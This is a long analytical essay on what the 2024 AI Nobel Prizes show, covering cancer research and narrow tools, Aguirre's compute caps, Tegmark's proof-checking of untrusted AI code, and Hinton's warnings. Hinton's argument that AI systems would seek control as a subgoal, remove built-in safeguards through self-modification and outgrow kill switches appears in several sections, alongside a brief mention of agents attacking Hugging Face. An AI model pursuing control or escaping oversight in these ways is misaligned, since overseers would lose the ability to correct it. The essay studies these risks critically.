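The wait would cost less if AGI could not deliver quick cures anyway. Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that it could not. She is a physician who directs the Futures Program at Tegmark's institute, and her father died of oesophageal cancer. Five-year survival for that disease was about 20% when she looked it up after his diagnosis, and 21.9% fourteen years later. (Not every cancer has been so stubborn. Time's *How AI Can Beat Cancer* (2026) reports that five-year survival in lung cancer nearly doubled in two decades.)

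She argues mainly against the assumption that medicine lacks intelligence. By some estimates, she writes, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days in 2020, while annual approvals of new drugs stayed flat for decades. In her view, there are already more brilliant scientists than laboratories can support, and the delays come from poor data, slow trials and bad incentives. In an interview with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, she said that most cancer trials need to follow patients for five or six years, and that more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people. New antibiotics can do well in trials and still not reach patients, because doctors hold them in reserve and companies can't earn enough from them.

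Her essay cites AlphaFold, without mentioning the prize, as a system that succeeded by "focusing on one well-defined challenge". Harris raised the prize in the interview and asked what made AlphaFold different from a cure for cancer. Javorsky agreed that AlphaFold was an incredibly significant breakthrough, but said it owed as much to data as to AI, since scientists all over the world had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank. She said cancer research in the United States has nothing similar, not even a shared national collection of genetic and imaging data that researchers can easily combine. *Superintelligence won't cure cancer* disagrees, arguing that cancer research already has the data, and stresses that protein research also had CASP to test predictions blind.

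Javorsky's evidence on trials is stronger than her evidence that intelligence is not the bottleneck, which relies on the large number of publications, a poor measure of insight. Amodei could reply that science is short of the few people who make major discoveries, even if it has a surplus of ordinary researchers. Javorsky also told Harris that computers covering the whole earth could not simulate one minute of a human body from physics. That may well be true, but AlphaFold learned from examples instead of simulating the physics of folding, and a general system might find shortcuts of its own.

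There is a bigger problem with using Javorsky's essay to show that narrow tools are enough. If missing data and slow trials would hold up a superintelligence, they will also hold up narrow models, which depend even more on good data. Javorsky accepts this. The roadmap on her site, AI vs Cancer, warns that all the promising AI projects in oncology "will fail to meet their potential" under present structural constraints. In the essay she mainly argues that AGI would not be enough, which does not show that narrow tools are. In *F Cancer*, a response to the essay, Marcus agreed with much but not all of it, and most liked its attack on "technosolutionism".

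She does compare ways to spend the next dollar. The US National Cancer Institute had $7.2 billion in 2025, about 1.3% of the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on the race to superintelligence in 2026. She would put more into AI tools for medicine and into measuring people's health over decades, as the UK Biobank has done with 500,000 volunteers. She would also use AI to lower the cost of existing treatments such as CAR T cell therapy, which is more than $400,000 per patient. This seems a sensible way to spend research money, but investors who gave up on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily put the money into cancer research.

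### Whether one success is enough

The obvious objection is that AlphaFold is one success and doesn't show that narrow tools will solve everything else. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, which uses AlphaFold, said that machines can now predict a protein's structure pretty well, but that this is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kind of problems in drug discovery (Fortune, 2026). *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds*, an essay that began as a 2026 conference talk, is about why AlphaFold is still one of only a handful of such models.

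Transformer says AlphaFold worked out nothing from first principles and learned from pictures of real proteins taken by generations of biologists. If Transformer is right, there is no general key to biology to carry over to other problems, and each new field will need its own archive before it can have its own AlphaFold. Some enthusiasts assume instead that the next problem will be similar. The article in Time says AlphaFold "decoded the rules" of folding, and that a new AI approach is to cancer biology what AlphaFold has become to protein science.

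The best reply is to cite narrow successes other than AlphaFold. Javorsky lists AI that detects breast cancer in mammograms, predicts whether a compound will be toxic, or helps surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. Each works because somebody had collected the right data, and people can collect more. Jory Bell, who invests in biology companies for Playground Global, told Transformer that he tends to favour companies that have found a new way to create a dataset where none exists. Ricks's position isn't evidence for AGI either. He is betting on models trained on specialised biological data because he thinks most large language models can't handle the nuances of biology. So there is decent support for a weaker claim, that narrow tools can keep producing important results wherever people do the preparatory work.

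Mathematics is harder for this side to explain, because general models are already doing work there that would once have seemed to need a special-purpose system. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, of Google DeepMind, calls AlphaFold the "prototypical example" of AI in science and mentions its Nobel Prize. But he also describes a large language model that discovered new algorithms and proved mathematical results people had studied for many years, when his team coupled it with a "harness" of supporting software. Javorsky grants that AI can speed up mathematics and physics enormously, and confines her argument to biology.

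That counts against "narrow tools are enough" but not necessarily against "tool AI is enough", since Aguirre's category includes general models under close human direction. However, a model that is both general and highly capable has two of the three dangerous properties, and Aguirre says such systems need major efforts to manage. He also admits that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. AlphaFold could never become an agent by accident, so its good record on control doesn't carry over to models that could.

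### Dangerous tools

Narrow systems can also do harm. In the week of the prizes, Axios reported concern that AI might put cutting-edge science in the hands of bad actors, and biology is the clearest case. In protein design, Baker's field, a method that finds a protein to block a virus could also help someone find a toxin or make a pathogen more dangerous. Similarly, Javorsky's example of software that predicts which compounds are toxic, intended to help developers discard them, could help someone choose a poison.

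Tegmark's test doesn't account for misuse. A program that designed pathogens with superhuman skill and did nothing else would have only one of his three properties, so it would pass as a controllable tool even though the person controlling it could use it to cause harm.

A design is still a long way from a weapon. An attacker would have to make it in a laboratory and get it to work, and the slow experiments that delay new drugs would delay the attacker too. The delay would probably be shorter, because a weapon doesn't have to go through years of trials to show that it is safe in people.

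Aguirre takes these dangers seriously. Someone with enough money and bad intentions could already hire a team of chemists to design a chemical weapon, he writes, but willing chemists are hard to find. AI could give many more people a capable and loyal assistant for the job. He thinks improved versions of present safeguards may be enough while developers control access, but once they release a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove the safeguards. He therefore wants strict limits on public release, like those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. Such limits are hard to reconcile with using AlphaFold as the example of a good tool, since much of its appeal is that anyone can use its predictions. Limits on a few hazardous functions, such as the design of toxins, would interfere with useful science much less than limits on all biological AI would.

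Aguirre also answers that AGI would make all this worse. That seems right for misuse, because a general agent could help with the laboratory work, the purchasing and the concealment as well as the design. A defender of general-AI labs might reply that more capable systems would also be better at detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines. Aguirre finds it hard to see how more powerful systems would help, short of putting them in charge and hoping for the best. He calls tool AI only "probably" manageable, and his answer to whether people can manage it is "a clear...maybe".

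### Whether a ban could work

The case for narrow tools matters little if nobody can stop AGI. Asked whether the world could stay with simpler tools, Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification, "Not doing things is very easy." That is true for a single company, but he also explained that companies don't stop because each believes the others would carry on and replace it. He concluded that the United States and China would have to press all the leading labs to stop at the same time.

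Tegmark thinks the two governments have reason to do so, because no government, China's included, wants to create something that would take away its power. He argues that humanity has already banned other risky technologies, such as human cloning. That comparison is rather weak, because there was never much money to be made from cloning, while Aguirre himself says that AI companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. The point about power is better, but it applies only to leaders who believe they would lose control. A government that expects to keep control of AGI has a strong reason to get there first.

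Public opposition has grown since the prizes. In October 2025 several Nobel laureates joined warnings about superintelligence (The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025). In September 2026 several developments encouraged Yampolskiy, including a US government ban on a few models and an appeal by perhaps 1,200 lab workers for the means to slow down. These are still very far from a permanent worldwide ban.

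Aguirre makes the most practical proposal, which is for governments to measure the computing power used to train and run AI models and set hard caps on both. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so regulators would know where to look, and the chips could have security features that help enforce the caps. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability for any harm, while makers of more limited tools would get legal protection. AlphaFold matters most to this part of his case because, by his figure, it used a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, so a cap low enough to prevent AGI would still leave room for many systems like it.

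Computing power is an imperfect measure of what a system can do. Yampolskiy agrees that AI systems are becoming more efficient and that the cost of running them is collapsing. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore allow more capable models every year, and regulators would have to keep lowering it until it might affect useful narrow systems too. Aguirre expects any level of capability that somebody develops to spread in the long run, because it is software and people want it. A cap could work for years, perhaps many, but it seems unlikely to last forever, as Yampolskiy's permanent ban would require.

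Tegmark has proposed a technical way to make powerful tools trustworthy. People would write an exact specification, and a powerful but untrusted AI would write the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. People would then verify the proof with a simple checker. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so nobody would need to trust the AI or understand its work. By his 2025 talk, the success rate in his group's research on this had reached 96%.

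This could help a lot with software, where people can often state exactly what a program should do. It would help less with medicine, since nobody can write a formal specification of a drug that is safe in people. It also relies on a powerful AI to write the tools, and the harder the tools are to write, the more that AI may have to resemble the systems Tegmark wants to prohibit.

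## Geoffrey Hinton's use of his prize to warn of catastrophe

Hinton had been warning about AI for more than a year before he won. He left a senior research post at Google in 2023, and Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto colleague who works on AI safety, persuaded him to go public with his fears. The Academy then honoured him for helping to start the technology he was warning about, and he began using the prize in his warnings almost immediately.

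In Hinton's first interview as a laureate, on the Nobel Prize's page *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), the interviewer asked whether the prize would make a difference. Hinton hoped it would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying", referring to large language models. So he first thought of using the prize to argue against linguists who follow Noam Chomsky and think it is nonsense to say that such models understand anything.

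The dispute over whether language models understand language matters to Hinton's warning, because someone who thinks the models only perform a statistical trick has little reason to expect them to outthink people. But the warning doesn't strictly depend on that dispute, since a system that can plan better than its operators is a problem for them whether or not linguists agree that it understands.

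By December, Hinton saw a broader use for the prize. He said in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* (2024) that it would be useful when he talked about AI risks, because "it will make people take me more seriously." In his Nobel lecture on 8 December, he explained Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines without equations, while Hassabis used his own lecture that day to make the case for AGI. Hinton did most of his warning in interviews.

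### The argument he made in Nobel week

In an interview filmed two days before the lecture and published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he began by distinguishing two kinds of risk. In the first, people are still in charge and do harm with AI, for example by faking videos to corrupt elections, writing better phishing emails, or designing a virus like the one that causes Covid. He was especially worried about companies releasing their models' weights, which he called "crazy", because anyone can then retrain the models for their own purposes. He also put job losses and biased decisions in this group, although neither requires anyone to intend harm. Bias worried him less than it worries many people, because researchers can freeze a model and measure how it discriminates, whereas people behave differently when they know they are being measured.

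The second kind of risk is that AI systems take control away from people altogether. Hinton's argument for this has several steps, some stronger than others.

Hinton's warning starts with the claim that AI will become more intelligent than people. He gave a 50% chance that this would happen in five to 20 years, then remembered that he had made the same guess a year earlier and changed it to four to 19, which kept the window at roughly 2028 to 2043. He said leading researchers disagreed about the date but hardly at all about whether it would happen. In a question-and-answer session reported in the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024), he explained that he had changed his mind after noticing how well digital systems share information. Copies of one network can pool what each has learned, while people have to explain things to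 each other slowly. He concluded that digital intelligence is probably "just a better form of intelligence than us".

Hinton next pointed out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he knew was a baby controlling its mother, where the difference in intelligence is small and the control took a lot of evolution to produce. This is suggestive, but it generalises from people and animals, whose drives evolved. A chess program can beat people without wanting to control them. In the Nobel-week interviews, Hinton didn't say why a very intelligent machine would want control.

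In a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, which Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton explained why an AI system might take control. A system given a goal works out subgoals, the intermediate things it needs to reach that goal, and control over its surroundings is useful for almost any goal. A moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that it should get rid of people, though a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. But he thought even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done". This explains most of why an AI might seek control, but it applies only to systems that pursue goals over time, since a program that answers one question and stops has much less opportunity to form subgoals.

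The last step in Hinton's argument is that nobody knows how to keep AI systems under human control. He told people who expect engineers to build in permanent control that engineers write only the program that tells a network how to learn. The network then takes its structure from the data, and nobody wrote that structure or knows exactly how it works. He compared training such a system to bringing up a child, which parents do mainly by setting a good example. He complained that developers train chatbots on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no parent would use to teach a child to read.

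Hinton said that anyone who says it will all be fine is crazy, and that anyone who says AI will inevitably take over is crazy too.

Hinton's demands that autumn were modest compared with the danger he described. On the telephone he said governments should force the big companies to spend far more of their resources on safety research, so that OpenAI, for example, couldn't make it a low priority. At a press conference later that day, reported in the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024), he added that many of the best young researchers should work on safety, and that governments should make large companies provide the computing facilities they need. He contrasted AI, for which he had no solution to offer, with climate change, where he said everybody knows that the answer is to stop burning carbon.

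This conclusion would follow from much weaker premises. If there is even a small chance of losing control of AI, and nobody knows how to prevent it, more research is worth paying for. But the argument doesn't establish how much research governments should demand, or what they should do if the research fails.

### Hopfield's worry

Hopfield was 91 when he won. According to the AFP report in CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024), he told reporters at Princeton by video link from England that, as a physicist, he was "very unnerved" by a technology whose limits he could not understand. He brought up ice-nine, a crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is meant to help soldiers cope with mud but ends up freezing the oceans. He said that with a large system, you can't know "whether some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in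 the works".

Hopfield's worry comes from the idea that won him the prize. A Hopfield network can recall a picture because many simple units acting together do something that no single unit does. Someone who knows every part of a much larger network may therefore still not know what the whole will do. So Hopfield's expertise bears directly on his warning, perhaps more directly than Hinton's does on his. Hopfield also claimed less than Hinton. He gave no date or odds, and mainly asked for a better understanding of how the systems work.

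Both laureates discussed precedents from biology. Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) reports that Hopfield compared AI today with gene editing a few decades ago, when he worked with other scientists to draw up ethical limits. An interviewer asked Hinton about the Asilomar conferences, where biologists met to agree on how to handle the dangers of their research. Hinton thought the conferences were a good model but expected AI to be much harder to handle, because it has many more practical uses than cloning.

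### What others did with the title

Campaigners soon began citing Hinton as a Nobel laureate. In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Tegmark, who was promoting tool AI that month, called this a "suicide race" in a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* (2024), and quoted "AI Nobel Laureate Geoff Hinton" as saying that once AI systems are smarter than people, "they will take control."

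There is no Nobel Prize for AI, and the phrase makes a physics prize for work on neural networks sound like a qualification in predicting their future. The prediction Tegmark quoted alongside the title is also more confident than the one Hinton gave on 6 December, when he had time to explain himself and called people crazy for thinking a takeover is inevitable. Maybe Hinton spoke loosely in October, or just left out an "if".

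In October 2025 Hinton joined other laureates and celebrities in signing a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that it can be developed safely. The World's headline mentions the laureates, but its introduction doesn't name them or give their fields. This hardly matters if they are cited for their public standing, but it matters a great deal if they are cited as experts, since a prize in literature or medicine is no evidence that its winner can predict what a neural network will do. The statement's condition for ending the ban was sounder than its publicity, because it would leave the decision to agreement among experts rather than to any distinguished individual.

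By 2026 Hinton was advising legislators. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) announced a bipartisan meeting on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The lawmakers had presumably been drafting the bill for some time, so it is unlikely to have come from the briefing. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, which left open the possibility of lifting the ban.

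### His position in 2026

Hinton's warnings had become more urgent by then, and his demands more specific. After the Senate briefing he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In October 2026 he said that people had "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. Two years from then is almost exactly the early end of the window he gave in Stockholm, so his estimate had changed less than his wording suggests.

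He also wants governments to regulate the most capable AI models somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates new medicines, requiring companies to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Independent evaluators would test the models, since he thinks a voluntary slowdown by the companies is better than nothing but not enough. Three years earlier, Grosse had also put the burden of proof on those who consider AI safe, telling the New Statesman (2023) that people who dismiss the risks "need to make more precise arguments for why our systems are safe".

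Hinton told CNN that an emergency "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). On 13 October he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global organisation to decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities and to record each failure.

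It is harder to say whether Hinton wants AI development to slow down. In 2023 he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", and Fortune (2023) reported that he thought developers should carry on and put comparable resources into safety. In September 2026 he still compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. But *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) places him firmly among those who want to slow down. Kennedy quotes him only asking whether to join a safety-minded company such as Anthropic and hope that it gets there first, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". He had clearly moved some way from his 2023 position, though the firmest wording is Kennedy's. Whatever his view, a rule that companies must prove safety before release would slow them down if regulators enforced it.

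He has also tried to answer the question he left open in Stockholm, of how people might live with something cleverer than themselves. In August 2025 he returned to the mother and baby, proposing that developers stop trying to dominate AI and give it a "maternal instinct" instead (Rogelberg, 2025). A system able to rewrite its own code could remove the instinct, but in an interview at the end of that year he argued that it wouldn't choose to, just as most mothers would never switch off their concern for their children even if life would be easier without it, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. By October 2026 he was less sure. At a science festival in Tenerife he still urged developers to build in concern for people, but questioned whether it would last in systems that could change themselves, as EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate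 Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reported.

I think Hinton was right to become less sure. A mother who keeps her instinct already has it, and he acknowledges that evolution worked very hard to give it to her. Nobody has shown how to give a machine anything similar.

### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

The best-known attack on Hinton's forecasts in 2026 came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said on a *New York Times* podcast in September. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, and Huang called that figure "not grounded on science". *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports both the attack and Hinton's answer.

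Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that only a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents communicating with one another, and that now "it's all happened".

The bus comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks 10% is too small to worry about, but it doesn't answer Huang's complaint that the 10% has no basis. An engineer who says a bus has a one in ten chance of crashing can point to worn brakes and the records of similar buses, whereas there are no records of superintelligence. Hinton's number is a judgement, as he more or less conceded when he said he wasn't making a specific prediction. The comparison also doesn't fit his own policy very well, since he wants inspectors to check the bus and doesn't expect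 everyone to stay off it.

Huang overstated his case too. For decades Hinton predicted, against most of his field, that neural networks would learn to do complicated things such as handle language. He was right, and Nvidia owes much of its current value to that success. Huang also has an obvious commercial interest in AI's continued growth. The two are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. In the same interview, Huang said that AI labs should not ship systems they can't control.

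Disagreement from someone with Hinton's own background is much harder to explain away. On the day of the award, Hinton thanked two close colleagues, Bengio and Yann LeCun, as "very instrumental in developing this whole field". Bengio signed the October 2026 letter with him. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with both of them, has publicly dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Their disagreement shows that having helped to invent deep learning is not enough to settle the matter.

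### How far his authority reaches

Kennedy asks why anyone wouldn't listen to Hinton, who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works. People should listen, but Hinton's knowledge supports some parts of his argument much better than others.

The Academy honoured Hinton for his work on neural networks, above all the Boltzmann machine of the 1980s. It did not assess his forecasts or his ideas about regulation, and it did not endorse his claim that language models understand, which he hoped the prize would make more credible. In its lay account of the physics prize, the Academy says that "computers cannot think", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Heren reports in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans* that Hinton went further in an LBC interview and said that AI systems had developed consciousness. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness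 in a machine, so his prize adds practically no support to that statement.

Hinton's expertise counts most when he says that networks learn their structure from data and that nobody knows exactly how the result works. Few people are better placed to know this, and Hopfield agrees with him. His expertise also carries some weight on how fast AI is improving, but he admitted in Stockholm that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and wished he had worried sooner, so he had misjudged the timing for most of his career. When he discusses whether less intelligent beings can control more intelligent ones, he reasons from everyday examples that anyone can assess. He speaks about what governments should do as a well-informed citizen with no special training.

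A better reason than the medal to take Hinton seriously is that he is warning about the results of his own life's work. People usually deserve more trust when they speak against their own interest. According to Physics World, he told the Nobel press conference that he would do the same work again in the same circumstances but worried that it might lead to systems that "eventually take control". The warnings have made him more famous, so they haven't been entirely against his interest, but he could have accepted the prize and enjoyed the praise without giving them.

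Hinton's long defence of neural networks, with little support from others, is a tempting but weaker reason to believe his warnings. He compared it with the case of continental drift, which nearly all geologists rejected and which turned out to be true. But he also told young researchers that most ideas that seem right to them and wrong to everyone else really are wrong. Having been right once about something very important is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but not to adopt his estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

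### Why he can still be hopeful about medicine

At the Toronto press conference, Hinton said he hoped AI would make life better for everybody, and that in health care he was "convinced" it would. A few sentences later he warned of catastrophe. The hope and the warning are compatible because they mostly concern different systems. AlphaFold2 only predicts protein structures. It doesn't plan, so it doesn't need subgoals, and it couldn't take control of anything. Hinton fears systems that are more intelligent than people in all areas and that act to achieve goals.

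AlphaFold's success therefore doesn't answer Hinton's warning about control, although the Dominion Post editorial used the chemistry prize in roughly that way. Nor is that warning an objection to AlphaFold. His warnings about misuse, however, apply to narrow tools as well.

However, Hinton appears comfortable with at least some general AI systems while people can still direct them and check what they produce. In an October 2026 interview, he described discussing a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, OpenAI's general model. It designed the experiments, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, work that would once have taken about a week. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, also reports his view that AI is already too valuable in science, medicine and education for people to refuse it because of the risks.

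Hinton's position is more complicated than that of the campaigners who quote him, because he also hopes AI will bring medical benefits. If narrow tools could provide all of those benefits, the dangerous systems would not be needed for them, but if the best medical research comes to depend on general agents that plan for themselves, the systems he is hopeful about and the systems he fears will increasingly be the same. He has sounded gloomier about this lately. TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'* takes its headline from his remark that it might have been better never to develop AI. But he doesn't think people can give it up now, so he strongly emphasizes testing each new model before release.

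## Whether a Nobel Prize can settle anything about AI

Defenders of general-AI labs, campaigners for narrow tools and Hinton have all used the 2024 prizes to support claims about where AI is going. The prizes may be weak evidence for any of these claims. The committees judged work that was four to 42 years old, and they didn't have to decide whether AGI was coming or desirable. Some physicists thought the physics committee had misjudged even the old work.

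### Whether the physics prize was for physics

Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote on X that he was speechless. He liked machine learning but found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", and guessed that the Nobel "got hit by AI hype". Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in Munich, said the research "falls into the field of computer science", in a *Nature* report republished by Scientific American. She also complained that physics had lost its chance for publicity on the one day of the year when friends and family remember that they know a physicist and ask what the award was about. *A Nobel prize in physics for something that is not physics* (2024), a blog post from Case Western Reserve University, made the same objection. The writer had expected the prize to go to an advance in laboratory physics, like the very short light pulses that won in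 2023.

Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, replied that Hopfield and Hinton had combined physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, so the work "belongs to all of these fields". Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, said that physics "is becoming wider and wider" and that the prize should broaden too.

Parisi has a stake in this, since the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a book he co-wrote on the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Researchers used that theory to work out how many memories a Hopfield network can hold. But the connection also supports his side. The theory carried over because Hopfield's formula for the signal reaching a node is the one physicists use for the magnetic field on an atom from its neighbours, and his energy formula is one they use for magnets, so the objection seems wrong, at least for Hopfield.

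The objection that the work was not physics applies more strongly to Hinton. In The New World's *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?* (2024), the science writer Philip Ball defended Hopfield's award as physics but called Hinton "another matter", though he granted that the Boltzmann machine had clear links to theoretical physics. Anil Ananthaswamy, who wrote a book on the mathematics of machine learning, told *Nature* that the connection to physics became weaker in later work, especially in the feed-forward methods that made networks easier to train. Present-day AI is based much more on those methods than on the Boltzmann machine.

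Pritchard's remark about hype is harder to assess. Physics World's *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel prize for physics* rejected it outright. But the recent success of AI probably had a lot to do with the timing, since the Boltzmann machine was almost 40 years old in 2024 and ChatGPT was almost two. The committee may still not have been following a fashion, because committees often wait until a discovery has proved useful. They also define their subjects loosely. A former vice-chair of the Nobel Foundation told Ball that the prize-givers feel bound by Alfred Nobel's will but try to read it broadly, which has allowed them to honour earth science and the study of human evolution.

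The physics prize had gone to the foundations of computing before 2024. Scientific American's *Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, an opinion essay, mentions the 1956 prize for the transistor and Jack Kilby's share of the 2000 prize, for the integrated circuit. Both inventions proved enormously important, but nobody could have predicted from the 1956 prize what computers would eventually do.

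### Who deserved the credit

Stephen Grossberg, who began working on neural networks in 1957, complained that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had received the physics prize for models "they did not discover". In a post to a neuroscience mailing list on 21 October 2024, *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he listed people who had developed backpropagation before Hinton and his colleagues published it in 1986: Shun-ichi Amari in 1967, Paul Werbos in 1974 and David Parker in 1982. In another post he gave Werbos "modern priority" because Werbos's Harvard thesis had the method in its modern form, with worked examples. Gary Marcus quoted that post in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* and wrote that the Nobel citation seemed to credit Hinton with inventing backpropagation, "but, well, he didn't".

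Marcus is right about the history but wrong about the citation, which names no method. The Academy's press release names the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine but not backpropagation. The committee discussed backpropagation only in the longer scientific background, where it wrote that Hinton and his co-authors "reinvented" a scheme that others had already used. There it cited Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis from Helsinki and a 1982 paper by Werbos, but not Werbos's 1974 thesis, so his supporters can still object. When the neuroscientist Sara Solla told Grossberg that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine, he replied that he knew.

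Grossberg also complained about Hopfield, saying that he had published the model in Hopfield's 1984 paper years before that paper appeared, and that he and Michael Cohen had also found an energy-like function for such networks before then. Solla replied that Grossberg was ignoring Hopfield's much more famous paper of April 1982, which came out months before the journal received Cohen and Grossberg's. Grossberg said they had first submitted theirs in 1980, to a journal that then stopped publishing. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Thoughts about the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, Amari and William Little independently conceived the type of network now called a Hopfield net in the 1970s, and Hopfield acknowledged that he had considered other people's ideas. The Academy's references include papers by both Amari and Little.

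Jürgen Schmidhuber (2025), who co-invented a widely used network for speech and language, made the harshest accusation, calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in *IAIFI Research Panel*, an online discussion thread. He accused Hopfield and Hinton of republishing methods that Amari and the Ukrainian researcher Ivakhnenko had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He allowed that they might have done this unintentionally at first, but said they still failed to give credit in later surveys. He also reminded Marcus that plenty of work on backpropagation preceded Werbos.

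The evidence for earlier work is good, and the Academy accepts much of it, although its historical account leaves out Ivakhnenko. To support the separate charge of plagiarism, Schmidhuber would have to show what Hopfield and Hinton had read, which publication dates can't establish.

*Congratulations to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton!* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, noted that this was the first physics prize since 2015 to go to exactly two people. Up to three people may share a prize, so the committee could have included Amari or Werbos but chose not to.

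The dispute over who first found backpropagation has no bearing on what neural networks will be able to do. It matters mainly to people who rely on Hinton's authority as an inventor.

### Which achievements could have won

Marcus was enthusiastic about the chemistry prize. He has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules and search of older AI, and he called AlphaFold2's award the first Nobel Prize for that approach. In *Nobel Prizes and AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marc Rotenberg, who runs an AI policy centre, grouped the AI awards with the 2024 economics prize, which the economist Daron Acemoglu shared for research on institutions and prosperity. He wrote that the three awards sent "a remarkable message" about AI, with Hassabis representing its promise, Hinton its dangers and Acemoglu the way forward. That message seems to be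 Rotenberg's own, since three separate committees prepared the awards and Acemoglu's was not for work on AI.

If people with such different theories can all find support in the same prizes, the prizes probably do little to decide between them. One reason is selection, since what anyone can conclude about AI from the winners depends on what could have won.

The Nobel science prizes cover physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. There is no prize for computer science, as Rotenberg pointed out. There is also none for mathematics, where general models have done some of their most impressive work, so a general system that proved a great theorem would have no obvious category.

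The prize is also limited to three people. Baker, Hassabis and Jumper filled all three places in chemistry, so Hassabis and Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold2 could not share it. In 2026 the Academy gave the whole physics prize to Francis Halzen for an observatory that a large international team had built. A prize that goes to individuals is poor evidence about what kind of organisation makes discoveries, though defenders of general-AI labs want to use it that way.

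Committees also prefer work that has had time to prove itself. In *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, says that even a technique that immediately answers 30-year-old questions has to wait, because "you need to know this is not just a flash in the pan". In October 2024 ChatGPT had been public for less than two years, and no general system had a long scientific record. Biologists had already been using AlphaFold2 for more than three years. Any AI system that won in 2024 was therefore going to be a narrow one, however useful general systems might later become. Campaigners can fairly say that a narrow system deserved a Nobel Prize, but they can't use the lack of a prize for general systems as evidence against those systems.

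Finally, a prize for one successful narrow tool doesn't show how often such tools succeed, because prizes leave out failures. Other teams may have tried to build something like AlphaFold for other problems and failed, and no committee publishes a list of those attempts.

### The prizes of 2025 and 2026

After the 2024 awards, one physicist joked that all future prizes in physics and chemistry would go to machine learning. None of the six science prizes since has honoured AI work. The table draws on three announcements: the Academy's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) and *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026), and the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026).

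| Year | Prize | Laureates | Work honoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Physics | John Clarke, Michel Devoret, John Martinis | Quantum effects in electrical circuits |
| 2025 | Chemistry | Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson, Omar Yaghi | Porous materials built from metals and organic molecules |
| 2025 | Medicine | Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell, Shimon Sakaguchi | How the immune system avoids attacking the body |
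| 2026 | Physics | Francis Halzen | The IceCube observatory and high-energy neutrinos from space |
| 2026 | Chemistry | Henri Kagan, Kenso Soai | Reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules |
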